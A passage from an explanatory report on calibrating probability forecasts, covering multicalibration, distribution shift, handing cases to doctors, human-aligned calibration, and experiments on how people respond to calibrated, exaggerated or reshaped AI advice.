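In the table, the first correction raises the forecast for women who smoke from 30% to 50%. The women still at 30% are now all non-smokers, so the next search finds their rate of 10% and lowers their forecast to match. The next two corrections do the same for male smokers and then male non-smokers, so adding one group to the list leads to the right number for everybody.

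The process has to end because each correction makes the forecasts more accurate. Moving a share w of all forecasts by a gap g lowers the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by wg². If every correction covers at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.1, the distance falls by at least 0.0001 each time. It starts no higher than 1, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Repeated searches of one record can turn up gaps that are due only to luck, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from research on data privacy to limit this risk.

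Adding more groups to the list requires few extra cases, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups and small permitted errors require many more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of ε generally takes about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases instead of four. Ordinary calibration needs fewer cases partly because a forecaster can achieve it by estimating only the base rate. With a few separate groups, an analyst can calibrate each one on its own records, and the requirement stays close to 1/ε². The requirement is higher when there are more than two possible outcomes. According to *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026), a forecaster of k outcomes needs about 1/ε<sup>k+1</sup>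 cases, so with three outcomes halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out that work on multicalibrated models is mostly theoretical, with few tests on real problems. She became interested in the subject after hearing several theorists say that communicating uncertainty was easy, since one could just use such a model. It is unclear what researchers should do when there are very many possible diagnoses, or when patients differ in too many ways to divide neatly into groups.

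Even a multicalibrated forecast is an average over a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that calibration for every conceivable group would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Nobody can check one patient's probability by repeating the case either, because, as Collina and colleagues observe, no two patients have exactly the same medical history and sequence of readings. A patient may therefore belong to a group that the calibration did not cover and for which the probability is badly wrong.

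### After conditions change

A model can also lose its calibration after someone has checked it. Suppose the hospital opens a transplant unit, and 80% of the patients given a 30% risk now have weak immune systems. Their infection rate rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, although the risk for each kind of patient hasn't changed. A model that had given 50% to patients with weak immune systems and 10% to the others would still be calibrated. Calibration within the right groups thus protects users against a change in the mix of patients, but not against a new strain of bacteria that doubles everyone's risk.

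Keeping a model calibrated when conditions change after deployment is a challenging open problem, according to ICLR Blogposts. Developers need outcomes to detect the change, but they may be unable to get them because of privacy rules or costs. Hullman suspects that in fields such as medicine, people commonly check calibration before a model goes into use but only sporadically afterwards.

If outcomes arrive after each forecast, a method like Foster and Vohra's can guarantee calibration in the long run, however conditions change. Collina and colleagues describe a version that does this for many groups at once. It runs many tests, such as whether forecasts near 30% have been too low for women, and gives more weight to the tests that the forecasts are failing. But the guarantee covers the average over the whole record, so forecasts can still be miscalibrated for patients who arrive in the first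 weeks after a change.

### Estimating losses and handing over cases

How much this matters depends on what the user wants the probabilities for. ICLR Blogposts separate two tasks that research papers often treat as one.

The first is estimating an average loss before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose an image classifier's confidence in its answer is 0.6 for half of the images and 0.4 for the other half. If the confidence is calibrated, the classifier must be right about 50% of the time, and nobody has to label an image to find that out. More generally, if the event costs L₁ when it happens and L₀ when it doesn't, the estimate for N cases with calibrated probabilities p<sub>i</sub> is

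$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i L_1 + (1-p_i)L_0\big]$$

A bank can use calibrated probabilities to plan its lending. Suppose it earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default, so lending is profitable on average when the risk of default is below 20%. A calibrated model gives 600 applicants a 10% risk and 400 a 30% risk. Lending to the first group should earn 600 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 300 units, and lending to the second should lose 200. The bank can calculate both figures before any loan falls due. But if the true default rate behind the 10% forecasts were 30%, the bank would lose 300 units on the loans it expected to earn 300 from.

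The second task is choosing which cases to hand to a human. This requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which is closely related to resolution. The table compares four models, each right on half of all cases. For each model, the hospital keeps the answers to the half of cases where the model is more confident and sends the rest to a doctor. The confidence figures come from ICLR Blogposts. This report adds the doctor, who is assumed to be right 75% of the time on any set of cases.

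| Model's confidence in each half | Actual accuracy in each half | Accuracy on the cases kept | Overall accuracy with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 77.5% |

The first three models are perfectly calibrated, but only the third improves on the doctor working alone. The fourth is overconfident in both halves, but it does as well as the third because it ranks the cases in the same order.

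Calibration helps the hospital decide which cases to leave to the model and which to send to the doctor. The second model's confidence is only 0.6 on the better half of its cases, so the hospital can see that the doctor is more reliable even there and send the doctor everything. The fourth model's numbers are no use for this. A manager who wanted 80% accuracy would see an average confidence of 0.8, leave every case to the model, and get 50% accuracy. But with a sample of known outcomes, the manager could find the right cut-off without calibrated probabilities.

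ICLR Blogposts trace the confusion to the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on neural networks, which illustrated the need for calibration with the example of handing patients over to doctors when a network's confidence is low. Some later work found that techniques for improving calibration can make discrimination worse. One is label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme answers. A hospital that adopted such a technique to make handovers safer might make them less safe.

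### Users who know something the forecaster does not

A doctor who takes over a case usually has information the model lacks. Hullman remarks in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* that if we wanted experts to trust a model blindly, we could automate the decision. We keep the doctor partly because the patient's conversation or mood may reveal something that is hard to enter into a computer. The doctor may also notice that the model's assumptions no longer hold. Hullman leaves open whether experts add as much as people expect.

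Experts may also have to answer for single decisions. A doctor accused of negligence might need to show that nobody could have made a less harmful choice with the information available. A calibration record can't show this, because it doesn't show whether a better-informed forecast was possible. Many different models can be calibrated on the same population and still give the same patient different probabilities.

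It can also be hard to combine a calibrated forecast with one's own knowledge. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a person rational if a rise in their own confidence or the model's makes them more willing to act, and never less. They prove that calibrated confidence can prevent such a person from ever finding the best policy.

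Their proof uses an example with three levels of confidence on each side. The table below illustrates it with invented figures for 600 patients. Each filled cell shows how many of its 100 patients would benefit from a treatment.

| Model's confidence | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence medium | Doctor's confidence high | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.4 | – | 70% | 10% | 40% |
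| 0.7 | – | – | 70% | 70% |
| All | 10% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is informative, since more patients benefit when it is higher. Suppose that treating a patient who would benefit is as valuable as not treating one who wouldn't. The best policy is then to treat the patients in the three cells with 70%, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients.

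A doctor who follows the rule can't do this. If they treat patients when the model's confidence is 0.3 and their own is high, they must also treat when the model's confidence is 0.4 and their own is high, even though only 10% of those patients benefit. The best policy that obeys the rule makes the right decision for 400 patients. The doctor would do equally well by treating only when the model's confidence is 0.7, whatever their own opinion, so using that opinion as well adds nothing.

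"Rational" is a strong word for this rule, because a doctor who had the table would be foolish to follow it. The rule is reasonable for someone without the table, as people using a new system usually are. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

The condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, **human alignment**, rules out this kind of reversal. Write h for the person's confidence and b for the model's. The condition is

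$$P(\text{event} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{event} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The event must not become less likely when each kind of confidence stays the same or rises. The table breaks this condition by 60 percentage points because, when the doctor's confidence is high, the benefit rate falls from 70% to 10% as the model's confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If the condition holds exactly, some policy that obeys the rule is the best possible. If it holds within a tolerance α, the best such policy loses at most 2.5α per decision, where a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

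Multicalibration, with the doctor's levels of confidence as the groups, is one way to correct the model's numbers. When the doctor's confidence is high, it changes 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.1, and leaves 0.7 unchanged. At medium confidence, it changes 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.7. A doctor who then treats whenever the corrected number exceeds 0.5 gets all 480 cases right. The doctor has to enter an opinion before the system gives a forecast, and the system needs enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence. The corrected number already includes the doctor's opinion, so the doctor no longer has to combine that opinion with the forecast.

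### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned over $50,000. They gave an answer, saw advice and could then revise their answer. The table shows the largest violation of alignment in each task. The other columns show how often a positive case got higher confidence than a negative one.

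| Task | Largest violation | People alone | Advice alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Art | 0.058 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Income | 0.298 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

People with advice did better than the advice alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment, and only slightly. The results for the other three tasks don't follow the theory closely. Alignment was worst for income, yet people with advice almost matched the advice alone on that task. They fell furthest short of it on art, where alignment was fairly good. Because the tasks also differ in many other ways, four of them are too few to test the theory well, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked readers to treat the conclusions with caution.

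Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, 302 of them to supply data for recalibration and about 100 for each of four groups. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a model's probability of red and could change their guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

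In three groups, the model was perfectly calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, half of the piles had a few more red cards than the probability implied and half had a few fewer. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more than implied, and too many when it had fewer. The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in that group, and 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two.

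Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups had also seen different cards, so the quality of people's own evidence changed along with alignment. The fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but it used a model that the researchers had multicalibrated. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

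Alignment may also affect how quickly people learn when to rely on a model. With four levels of their own confidence and 13 of the model's, a user has 52 combinations to learn about. If the event becomes more likely as the model's confidence rises, the user only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider a person with |H| levels of confidence and a model with |B|. They prove that, with alignment, the total loss while learning over T decisions can grow in proportion to √(|H| T log T). Without alignment, it is at least proportional to √(|H| |B| T) in the worst case.

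They replayed the card game and the four earlier tasks with learning algorithms in place of people. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task, where the event did not reliably become more likely as the model's confidence rose. Whether people learn in a similar way remains untested.

### How people respond to the numbers

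The cases so far assume that the user reads the probability correctly. But people may not give a calibrated probability the right weight, and then a miscalibrated one could lead them to better decisions.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with the same four kinds of task. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. People changed their answers only about half the time after seeing it. The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to find the distortion that should make final answers most accurate. The distorted advice recommended the same answers with more confidence, raising even the weakest advice well above 50%.

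Researchers recruited 50 Americans for each task and gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British follow-up with 50 people per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the art task and 1.7 on the cities task, or 5.2 overall. The improvement across both countries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

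This worked because the advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people on their own were right on 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were larger on the two tasks with the more accurate advice. Exaggeration would do harm where the user is right more often than the model. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't notice the exaggeration and start discounting it, as Savage feared users would. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use.

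Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played bank officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw a forecast of repayment and could revise their rating. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

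Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts about equally, and their decisions followed both about equally closely. A small difference could easily have gone undetected, because 30 or 35 people saw each version, with only 20 cases each.

A third version adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues therefore applied an approximate inverse of that distortion, which turns 80% into about 94% and 10% into about 4.5%. Trust again stayed the same, but participants' decisions followed these forecasts more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments.

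The study doesn't report whether the reshaped numbers led to better decisions, and people can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly. The reshaped numbers are also fitted to an average person, using a setting from a survey of Americans. Someone who reads probabilities accurately, and whose protection against rain costs 7% of the loss it would prevent, should buy it when the chance of rain is 10%. If the forecast shows 4.5%, they will go without.
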